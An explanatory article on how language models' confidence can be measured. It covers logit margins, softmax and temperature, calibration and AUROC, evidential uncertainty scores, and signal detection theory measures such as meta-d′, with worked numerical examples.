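# Internal evidence margins and the confidence a language model expresses

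## Logits, margins and the kinds of confidence

A language model's evidence margin is the difference between the score it gives the answer it picks and the score it gives the strongest alternative. Researchers use it as one measure of the model's confidence, along with the probability of the answer, the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer, and the model's own statements, such as "I am 80% sure". A model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so whoever acts on its output (often another program) needs some other sign of which answers to check. The measures do not always agree, and most users cannot see all of them.

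### One question, from logits to a letter

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Before writing each token, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and is meaningful only relative to the other logits from the same step.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, used a question that makes the steps easy to follow. Their prompt names two cities, labels them A and B, asks which has the higher population and tells the model to answer with exactly one letter. Suppose the network gives the token "A" a logit of 7 and the token "B" a logit of 5, and that every other token scores too low to matter. The softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, raises *e* to the power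 of each logit and divides by the total:

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7}+e^{5}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88$$

B gets the remaining 0.12. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities, so over many runs it prints A about 88 times in 100. An operator can change those odds with the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the draw, or remove the randomness by always taking the top-scoring token. Either way, the reader sees only one letter, and an A that led by a tenth of a logit looks the same as an A that led by ten logits.

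Kumaran and colleagues subtract B's logit from A's and call the result the logit difference. Its sign shows which city the model favours, and its size shows how strongly. That size is the evidence margin, here 2. Only the difference matters: logits of 107 and 105 would give the same 0.88. For two options, the probability of the favoured answer is the logistic function of the margin *m*:

$$P(\text{favoured answer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

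A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.98 and 6 gives 0.998. Going from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while going from 4 to 6 adds less than two, so answers with quite different margins can have almost the same probability when it is near 1. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports that, for two models, between 65 and 94% of the scores from token probabilities were above 0.99, where rounding to four decimals makes many of them identical.

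The formula gives A's share of the combined probability of A and B, not its probability over the whole vocabulary, because "a", "The" and thousands of other tokens also get a little of the probability. With three or more serious candidates, the margin over the runner-up is no longer enough to determine the top candidate's probability.

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, use "margin" differently, to mean the gap between the two highest *probabilities*. For the city question, this would be 0.88 minus 0.12, or 0.76. Unlike the evidence margin, which has no upper limit, this gap can never exceed 1.

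### Six signals that go by the name of confidence

| Signal | What it is | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence margin | Gap in logits between the chosen answer and its strongest rival | Logits, or log-probabilities for both answers |
| Answer probability | Softmax probability of the answer token | Log-probability of that token |
| Length-averaged log-probability | Mean log-probability over the tokens of a longer answer | Log-probability of every token in the answer |
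| Probability of "True" | Probability of the token "True" when the model judges its own answer | Log-probabilities from a second query |
| Sample agreement | Share of repeated samples that give the same answer | The text of several replies |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase in which the model reports how sure it is | The text of one reply |

Single letters are convenient, but most answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of numbers below 1 shrinks as the answer grows, which would make every long answer look doubtful. Averaging the logarithms removes that effect. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses this formula for an answer of *L* tokens:

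$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. If a model writes a city name in three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, their product is 0.51. Their mean log-probability is −0.22, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.80. Neither figure is the probability that the city is correct. A token can score high simply because it completes a name the model has already begun, so Cacioli describes the score as a measure of fluency that also reflects answer quality.

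The score also depends on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models and measured their token probabilities in different contexts. The mean score was 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt under which the model had written it. A description of a model's token confidence is therefore incomplete without the prompt.

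The probability of the token "True" comes from a second question, in which the experimenter shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is correct. Kim and Kang credit this method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). The second question has its own logits and its own margin, between "True" and "False", which can be narrow even when the original choice between A and B was not close.

In the city question, sample agreement is only a noisy estimate of the answer probability. At a temperature of 1, the expected share of A's equals the answer probability, and the share in ten draws would typically miss 0.88 by about 0.1. Agreement measures something different when the model writes out reasoning before it answers, because each sample may then reason differently, and agreement reflects how many of those lines of reasoning reach the same answer. Kissling and colleagues use a related signal,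 agreement across five rewordings of one statement.

Experimenters measure stated confidence by asking the model for it. Kim and Kang's prompt requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. The reply may contain "0.8", but the model samples those characters as tokens from a fresh set of logits, and no step copies the answer's softmax probability into the sentence. The stated numbers are also coarse. Cacioli cites work by Dai in which more than 78% of responses on a 0–100 scale fell on three round values. Hedges and refusals also convey confidence, since a reader takes "possibly" or "I can't tell" as a sign of doubt. Stated confidence, hedging and sample agreement make up expressed confidence, the part that shows in the output.

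### Who can observe which signal

Developers can read a model's logits, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, on their own hardware. Everyone else uses an API, which accepts prompts and returns text. Some providers also return log-probabilities for a few top tokens, so *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) places methods based on token probabilities between those that need only the text and those that need the network's internals.

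Where they do, an outsider can recover the margin. The softmax divides both answers' scores by the same total, the total cancels, and

$$\log P(A)-\log P(B)=\text{logit}_A-\text{logit}_B$$

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) applies this to yes/no questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The method works only if the rival appears in the list the provider returns. In five cases with GPT-4o-mini, "yes" or "no" was missing, so the comparison failed.

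Access to log-probabilities has narrowed. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still documents them for up to 20 tokens per position, with a warning that support varies by model. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return 20, GPT-5 returns none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five, but only in some configurations. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, but according to Hsiao, Google dropped it in Gemini 3.0 Pro that November. Anthropic's Claude models have never had it.

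Some providers also restrict the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, and every request to GPT-6 Astra must use reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性* describes an interface that ignores requests for log-probabilities and caps the temperature at 1. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the interface also returns an error for any temperature below 1.

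Outside users of these models therefore see only the text. They can ask for a stated confidence, or repeat the question and count how often each answer appears. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary deployment, where people and automated agents see only what the model writes. Limited access also skews the research, because outsiders have to study margins mostly in open-weight models, many of them small, and results for the strongest closed models depend on researchers with inside access. For example, Kumaran's group, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, could read answer logits from Gemini Flash 3.

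Even with that access, the signal is hard to measure in a model that reasons before answering. The model has no clear answer logit until it commits to an answer, and the signal saturates once it has put the answer into words. Kumaran and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and asked for the answer there. Accuracy at the cut did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning.

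### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good in two different ways, one of which is calibration. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define it, a model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, not of a single answer. When accuracy is lower than confidence, the model is overconfident.

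The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts *N* answers into *K* bins by confidence (0.8 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1.0 and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k)-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect.

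The other desirable property is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

Cacioli uses two imaginary models to show how much calibration and discrimination can differ. The flat model always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The graded model reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and is right 80% of the time. The flat model's ECE is 0. For the graded model, 80 answers in every 100 have a gap of 0.05 and 20 have a gap of 0.60, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. The flat model is therefore much better calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because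 it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, while the graded model's AUROC is 1.0.

Someone who must accept every answer unchecked should take the flat model, which is after all more accurate. Someone who can check some of them should prefer the graded one. Setting aside its 60% answers leaves 80 answers, all correct, whereas the flat model's ten errors sit among 100 answers with identical labels. The graded model's miscalibration is also easy to repair, by reading 95% as 100% and 60% as 0%. No relabelling can help the flat model. (Real models never separate their answers this cleanly.)

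The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the analyst put all the graded model's answers into one bin, average confidence would be 0.88 against an accuracy of 0.80, and the ECE would drop to 0.08 with no change in the model.

Cacioli takes the example to show that ECE gives the wrong model the better score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because it ignores whether the confidence values match actual accuracy. Which side is right depends on the decision. Picking the 20 most doubtful answers for a human reviewer requires only a ranking, but a rule such as "act without asking if the chance of being right is above 95%" requires calibrated probabilities. Developers publish little that would help with such a rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and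 Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

A margin is naturally a ranking score, so it has an AUROC without any conversion, but it has no ECE until someone chooses a function to turn it into a probability. Kumaran and colleagues divide the margin by a constant, which they fit on separate trials, and then apply the logistic function. This is temperature scaling, and unlike changing the sampling temperature, it doesn't affect which token the model prints. It can greatly improve the ECE, but it doesn't change the AUROC because it preserves the order of the margins.

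These definitions and calculations do not guarantee that a wide margin goes with a right answer. Training shapes the logits to predict text, and a model can predict a common misconception with a very wide margin. Whether the margin tracks correctness, and on which kinds of question, is an empirical matter, as is whether the confidence a model states follows the margin or draws on something else. A model's margins could separate right from wrong answers well (high sensitivity, in signal detection terms) while its threshold for sounding sure (its criterion) is so low that it sounds sure of everything. In the city question, temperature and sampling change which letter appears and how often the samples agree, but not the logits. If a model first writes several sentences of sampled reasoning, however, those sentences become part of the text from which it computes the answer's logits, so the margin,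 the accuracy and the stated number may all change.

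## What the softmax formula implies about margins and temperature

Some of the effect of temperature on confidence follows from the softmax formula alone. For *K* options with logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the probability of option *i* at temperature *T* is

$$P_T(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}}$$

The calculation for the two cities used *T* = 1. Since *T* is positive, dividing the scores by it never changes which option has the highest score. As *T* approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 1, and as *T* grows, every option's probability approaches 1/*K*.

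In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) give an equivalent method that works without logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to one. At *T* = 0.5, this means squaring each probability, so the city question's 0.88 and 0.12 become 0.774 and 0.014, which rescale to 0.98 and 0.02. Anyone who can see all the probabilities at one temperature can therefore calculate them at any other.

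### Two options and more than two

With two options, temperature simply divides the margin *m*:

$$P_T(\text{favoured answer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.73 at *T* = 2, 0.88 at *T* = 1 and 0.98 at *T* = 0.5. Changing the temperature scales every question's margin by the same factor, so the ranking of questions, and therefore the AUROC, does not change.

This breaks down with three or more options. Write $m_j$ for the top option's lead over rival *j*. Then

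$$P_T(\text{top})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j}e^{-m_j/T}}$$

The evidence margin is the smallest of these leads, but every rival adds a term to the sum. Temperature changes how much the weaker or more numerous rivals contribute to it.

| Logits | Evidence margin | Top probability, *T* = 1 | Top probability, *T* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

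At *T* = 1 the first question looks safer, because the second has three rivals that together hold 40% of the probability. The order reverses below about *T* = 0.46, so at *T* = 0.25 the second question looks safer. Lowering the temperature shrinks the terms for distant rivals fastest, so the ranking comes to depend on the evidence margin, which is the gap to the nearest rival. The second question has the larger margin at every temperature.

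The margin limits how high or low the top probability can be. With *K* options and a margin of *m*, the top probability at *T* = 1 lies between $1/(1+(K-1)e^{-m})$ and $1/(1+e^{-m})$. For a four-option question with a margin of 2, the range is 0.71 to 0.88.

Reordering can matter in practice. Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, trained ten copies of a small image classifier with ten classes and used the gap between the two highest probabilities as its confidence. Dividing the logits by increasing constants changed none of the classifier's decisions, but the AUROC fell from 0.841 at *T* = 1 to 0.805 at *T* = 5 and 0.784 at *T* = 30. At such high temperatures the gap between two probabilities is nearly proportional to the gap between their logits, so 0.784 should be close to the AUROC of the raw evidence margin. In that classifier, the margin predicted errors less well than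 the probability gap at *T* = 1, presumably because the margin ignores every class except the top two. This was an unplanned analysis of a small image network, and language models may behave differently, but it is still a reason not to assume that the margin is the purer signal just because it comes earlier in the computation.

### Calibrating and sampling use the same formula

Temperature scaling and the sampling temperature both divide logits by a number. They differ in where the number comes from and what happens afterwards.

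Temperature scaling uses questions with known answers to find the *T* that gives those answers the highest average log-probability. Suppose a model has a margin of 2 on every two-option question, so it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.88. If only 73% of its preferred answers are right, the best fit is *T* = 2, which lowers 0.88 to 0.73. According to Mattei and Loureiro, D. R. Cox used the same one-number fit in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made it a standard tool in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), after finding that newer networks were less well calibrated even though they made fewer errors. They called it the simplest and fastest of the remedies they tried, and often the most effective.

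Temperature scaling is attractive mainly because it cannot change the top choice. Guo and colleagues also tried a more flexible method that multiplies the logits by a matrix of fitted numbers, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only method linear in the logits that always preserves the top choice.

If a model has a margin of 2 both on geography questions, where it is right 88% of the time, and on popular misconceptions, where it is right 30% of the time, no single *T* suits both. With two options, no *T* can bring confidence in the favoured answer below 0.5, so temperature scaling cannot indicate that the answer is probably wrong. If the model makes no errors on the test set, the best *T* is zero, which means total certainty. That certainty is unwarranted if there were no errors only because the set was small.

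A user or operator sets the sampling temperature by hand, usually without using labelled answers, and the setting changes the output. On the city question, the model prints A in 73% of runs at a temperature of 2, 88% at 1 and 98% at 0.5. Sample agreement also depends on the temperature, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without it. At *T* = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 yields 99% agreement, although the answer's probability at *T* = 1 is only 0.62.

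Sampling with the fitted *T* would be a mistake because it makes the output less accurate, even though the confidence is calibrated. In the example above, always printing the top answer is right 73% of the time. Sampling at *T* = 2 prints the top answer in 73% of runs and its rival in the rest, so the printed answer is right with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%.

Longer answers are also more complicated because the software applies the temperature separately at each token. A higher temperature always spreads out the probability for a single token, but Mattei and Loureiro found a two-token example in which it makes the whole sequence less varied. Each token is 0 or 1, and the first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1 the second token is almost a coin flip, and after a 0 it is 99% certain. Low temperatures favour the 1, which leads to the uncertain branch, so raising the temperature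 sends more runs into the predictable one. Going from *T* = 0.1 to *T* = 0.5 lowers the entropy of the whole sequence (a measure of how varied the outputs are) from 1.077 to 1.053. The drop is tiny, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real models. But it shows that the formula doesn't guarantee more varied text at higher temperatures, even though that is what usually happens in practice.

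### Why a margin might track the truth

The best theoretical reason to expect wide margins to go with right answers comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The loss at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose that after some context the text continues with "A" in a share *q* of cases and with "B" in the rest. A model that gives "A" the probability *p* has an average loss of

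$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = *q*. With *q* = 0.7, the loss is 0.61 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.76 at *p* = 0.9, so overconfidence costs something. The ideal margin is the logarithm of *q*/(1 − *q*), here 0.85. In other words, a perfectly trained model's margin is the log odds that text continues one way rather than the other. This holds at *T* = 1, the temperature at which training normally computes the loss.

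However, these odds are about which text comes next. After a question in an exam key, the next token is nearly always the right answer, so predicting the text is nearly the same as knowing the answer. But if ten web pages repeat a misconception for every page that corrects it, the ideal margin in that context is log 10, or about 2.3, in favour of the misconception, and a better-trained model would reproduce it more closely.

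*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) states that neither pretraining nor later training gives models an incentive for calibrated output probabilities. This claim is compatible with the argument because it concerns a different target. When a prompt asks for one random draw from a stated distribution, the model should spread its probability as the prompt describes. The tested models did this badly until extra training on such prompts cut the error by a median factor of two to four. Log loss rewards matching the text that tends to follow a prompt, which need not have the distribution that the prompt asks for.

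### One answer, many phrasings

The argument also concerns individual tokens, but users care about answers, and several tokens can express the same answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is the United States, and a model gives a probability of 0.2 to each of "US", "USA" and "America" and 0.4 to "Canada", each a single token. "Canada" is the top token, with an evidence margin of 0.69 over each of the others, even though the model gives the United States a total probability of 0.6.

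Temperature can now change the leading answer, which it could not do with single tokens. At *T* = 1, 60% of samples name the United States. At *T* = 0.5 the share is 43%, and as *T* approaches zero every sample names Canada. Repeated sampling at a low temperature would therefore show near-perfect agreement on Canada, which is the wrong answer.

The natural remedy is to add up the probabilities of all phrasings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated these sums by sampling 50 answers to each question at *T* = 1 and grouping them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, which measures how often the samples agree in meaning, regardless of wording.

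Nakkiran and colleagues use the loss to explain why such a number would be calibrated even though training never groups anything by meaning. A model might put 70% on its leading meaning across some set of questions but be right on only 60% of them. Moving a little probability away from every phrasing of that meaning, on just those questions, would then lower the loss. With only two candidate meanings, the loss would fall by about 0.02 per question. They proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume, plausibly, that pretraining will already have made easy improvements like these.

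This adjustment is easy only under certain conditions. The model writes one token at a time, so to shift probability away from all answers that mean "Paris", it must adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it has settled on a wording. It can do so only if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among meanings. That is likely for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem that takes a page of working, because the answer depends on reasoning the model has yet to write. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models (those with pretraining only) that answer directly, but makes no prediction for models that write out their reasoning or whose later training used a different objective.

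The prediction fitted the results of more than 650 test runs well, across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. In another test, with Qwen2.5 models, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question. The more accurate the add-on's predictions were, the better calibrated the model was.

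This is the strongest theoretical support for trusting a model's probabilities, but it covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. It also concerns only calibration, not discrimination.

### Does the softmax discard evidence?

Because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as logits of 30 and 28. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) use these numbers in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* to argue that the softmax discards valuable information. They imagine one question that a model met 3 times in training, with a different answer each time, and another that it met 3,000 times, with the same three answers in equal shares. The probabilities would be the same for both questions, although those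 for the second rest on far more evidence.

A low top-token probability can mean that a model knows many good answers or that it knows none. When asked to name a president, LLaMA-2 split probability between answers such as "Barack" and "Abraham", and its top token got only 0.377. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, since Obama and Lincoln are different people. The evidence margin has the same problem because it can be near zero when both leading candidates are right, so it makes sense as a measure of confidence only for questions with one correct answer.

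Ma and colleagues' proposal borrows from evidential deep learning, which *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced for classifiers. The network's outputs become the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. Its average probability for option *k* is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the parameters. A larger $\alpha_0$ means less doubt about that average. For example, parameters of (2, 2) and (200, 200) both describe a coin that is fair on average, but a large bias is much less likely under the second.

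For each token, Ma and colleagues take the *K* highest logits and use them directly as the $\alpha_k$. They then compute two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{AU}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\bigl(\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

Here ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm for large inputs. AU is high when the candidates are evenly matched, and EU is high when total evidence is low. A token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU). For the logits (20, 18), EU is 2/40 = 0.05, and for (30, 28) it is 2/60 = 0.033, so the second pair counts as better supported.

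EU can change even when the model's predictions don't. The training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to every logit leaves it unchanged, and training does not favor logits of 30 and 28 over 20 and 18. Lowering (20, 18) to (2, 0) also preserves the predictions, but it raises EU tenfold, to 2/4 = 0.5. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) derives the same point from the loss's second derivatives, which are zero in the direction of a common shift. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) warns that models with matching predictions can have very different logits for this reason, and subtracts a reference value from each model's logits before comparing them. A common shift does not change the evidence margin, because the constant cancels when one logit is subtracted from another.

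Ma and colleagues anticipate this and reply that the ordinary loss contains a hidden penalty on the size of the logits. They split the loss into the one used in evidential deep learning plus some remaining terms, which they interpret as the penalty. The algebra is correct, but it only adds and subtracts the same quantities. For the pair (20, 18) with the first option correct, the full loss is 0.127, with 0.644 from the evidential part and −0.517 from the rest. For (30, 28), the parts are 0.660 and −0.533, which still total 0.127. The reply fails because training acts on the total, which is the same for both pairs.

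Using raw logits as Dirichlet parameters is also somewhat arbitrary. With logits (20, 18), the Dirichlet's average probability for the first option is 20/38, or 0.53, although softmax gives that option 0.88. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that setting $\alpha_k=e^{z_k}$ instead makes the average equal to the softmax probability. Even then, adding the same constant to every logit multiplies all the parameters by the same factor, and the usual loss does not constrain their total.

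Still, a quantity that the loss doesn't fix might carry information by accident. A network's logits all come from shared weights, and familiar inputs might raise them. Ma and colleagues' results give this idea some support. On TruthfulQA, their score beat the entropy of the token probabilities for all six LLaMA models, by 2.4 to 7.5 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100). *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) has since adopted the method and sets negative logits to zero, which makes the result depend even more on where zero happens to lie.

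But the gain may not come from the absolute level. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) reports average logits close to zero in its experiments. If that were also true of a language model, a high top logit would mean a large lead over the average token, and that lead can be computed from the full list of softmax probabilities. Subtracting the average logit at each token and recomputing the score would test this, because any advantage that remained could not come from the absolute level.

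Two experiments suggest that total evidence adds little unless training is changed to control it. Hayta and colleagues trained networks to recognise 30 spoken words, then withheld uncertain answers until 99.9% of the remaining ones were correct. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, an ordinary softmax network still answered 88% of all test items correctly. Using total evidence instead gave 62%, with large differences between runs. Adding a training penalty on evidence for wrong answers raised that figure to 80%.

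In the other experiment, which used language models, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. Some probes used only features of the token probabilities, and others also used the model's hidden state. The hidden state determines the logits, including their absolute level, so any improvement from adding it should include whatever that level can contribute to probes of this kind. Across three models and three question sets, adding the hidden state raised AUROC by less than 0.01 in six of the nine comparisons and lowered it by 0.003 in a seventh. The two larger gains, 0.024 and 0.036, both came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

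## Signal detection theory as a measure of confidence

Signal detection theory measures separately how well an observer can tell two situations apart and how much evidence the observer needs before choosing one answer over the other. Accuracy depends on both. Two papers in an engineering journal introduced the theory in 1954, and it became the standard way to analyse experiments on perception.

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy gives the example of a person who hears something like footsteps on a foggy night. The person combines the sounds, the shapes in the fog and any other clues into one number, the strength of the evidence that someone is coming. The number is usually higher when someone is there, but it varies enough that an empty street sometimes produces a higher number than an occupied one. If the number exceeds a threshold, the person decides that someone is there.

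The city question fits this scheme. The number is A's logit minus B's, and the two possible states are "A is larger" and "B is larger". A model that always picks the top-scoring token answers A whenever the difference is positive, so its threshold is zero. Over many questions, the differences form one distribution when A is right and another when B is right, and the model makes errors because the two overlap.

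### Sensitivity, criterion and the ROC curve

The standard model assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their means in units of that standard deviation. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, usually measured from the midpoint between the means. (Landy measures it from the mean of the no-signal distribution, so published values of *c* are not always comparable.)

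Experimenters estimate both from two proportions. The hit rate *H* is the share of "yes" responses when the signal is present, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of "yes" responses when it is absent. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr]$$

An observer with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion at the midpoint detects 77% of signals and raises false alarms on 23% of the other trials. A stricter observer with the same d′, whose criterion is at the mean of the signal distribution, detects 50% of signals and raises false alarms on 7% of the other trials. If signals occur on half the trials, the stricter criterion lowers overall accuracy from 77% to 72%. The two observers are equally able to distinguish signals from noise, since the formulas give a d′ of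 1.5 for both, and only *c* differs, at 0 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hits against false alarms for every possible position of the criterion. Both observers are on the same curve, so both have an AUROC (the area under the curve) of 0.86. Landy shows that this area equals the accuracy of an observer who receives one observation from each distribution and picks the larger, so the AUROC is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. A single set of confidence ratings is enough to trace the curve. With a five-point scale, the analyst counts only a 5 as "yes", then a 4 or 5, and so on, which gives four points on the curve.

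The theory also gives a reason to treat distance from the criterion as confidence. When the two states are equally common, the log odds in favour of the signal equal d′ times the evidence's distance from the midpoint. At a d′ of 1.5, evidence at the signal mean gives log odds of 1.125, or a 75% probability that the signal is present. In the city question, the distance from the criterion is the evidence margin. Under these assumptions, a wider margin always means a better chance of being right, and multiplying the margin by a single fitted constant gives calibrated log odds.

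### Unequal variances

Real distributions often differ in spread. Suppose the signal distribution in the example has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, with its mean still 1.5 above the no-signal mean. The midpoint criterion now gives 65% hits and 23% false alarms, so the formula gives a d′ of 1.13. The stricter criterion still gives 50% hits and 7% false alarms, for a d′ of 1.5. An analyst who assumed equal spreads would conclude that sensitivity had risen by a third, although only the criterion had changed.

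Plotting z(*H*) against z(*F*) exposes the problem. Normal distributions produce a straight line on these axes, and its slope *s* is the standard deviation of the no-signal distribution divided by that of the signal distribution. Equal spreads give a slope of 1, and this example gives 0.5. A corrected index of sensitivity uses both the slope and the intercept of the line:

$$d_a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\times\text{intercept}$$

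The intercept here is 0.75, so d_a is 0.95 wherever the criterion is. The AUROC is 0.75.

When signal detection theory is applied to confidence scores, right answers are treated as the signal and wrong answers as its absence. Cacioli tested four open models on factual questions and found slopes from 0.78 to 1.18, which means that scores varied more for right answers in some models and more for wrong answers in others. Landy explains that in perception, when the signal distribution is much wider than the distribution without a signal, very low evidence also favours the signal. Similarly, if a model's scores varied much more for right answers than for wrong ones, the model could be right more often at its very lowest scores than at slightly higher ones, and a single cut-off would discard good answers. Cacioli found no such reversal when dividing each model's scores into quarters, but quarters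 are too coarse to reveal one confined to the very lowest scores.

### Judging one's own answers

In what psychologists call a Type 1 task, observers tell two states of the world apart. In a Type 2 task, they tell their own right answers from their own wrong ones, usually by rating their confidence. The AUROC that researchers report for a language model's confidence is a Type 2 AUROC.

In the standard model, the answer depends on which side of the criterion the evidence falls, and confidence depends on how far that same evidence is from the criterion. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) defines the Type 2 hit rate as the share of right answers given with high confidence, and the Type 2 false-alarm rate as the share of wrong answers given with high confidence.

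Putting the rates of high confidence for right and wrong answers into the formula for d′ gives a "Type 2 d′", but its value changes with the threshold for high confidence. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 1.5 and a midpoint criterion, and has high confidence whenever the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the midpoint. The observer is then confident in 52% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, which gives a Type 2 d′ of 0.97. The result is 0.84 if high confidence requires only half a standard deviation, and 1.13 if it requires two. Barrett and colleagues reject the measure because of this instability. The formula assumes normal distributions, but the criterion cuts each distribution in two, so neither the evidence behind right answers nor the evidence behind wrong ones is normally distributed.

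The Type 2 AUROC doesn't require normal distributions, but it depends on how easy the Type 1 task is. An observer who makes perfect use of the evidence has a Type 2 AUROC of about 0.73 when d′ is 1.5, and about 0.90 when d′ is 3. Easier questions therefore raise a model's score even if its ability to judge its own answers stays the same. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025), people's Type 2 AUROC across three datasets was on average 2.3 standard deviations higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest.

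The usual remedy is meta-d′, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Analysts fit it to the ratings by maximum likelihood, while d′ comes from the answers alone. Both are in the same units, so their ratio, meta-d′/d′, measures efficiency. If d′ is 1.5 and meta-d′ is 1.2, the ratio is 0.8, meaning that the ratings reflect only part of the evidence behind the answers.

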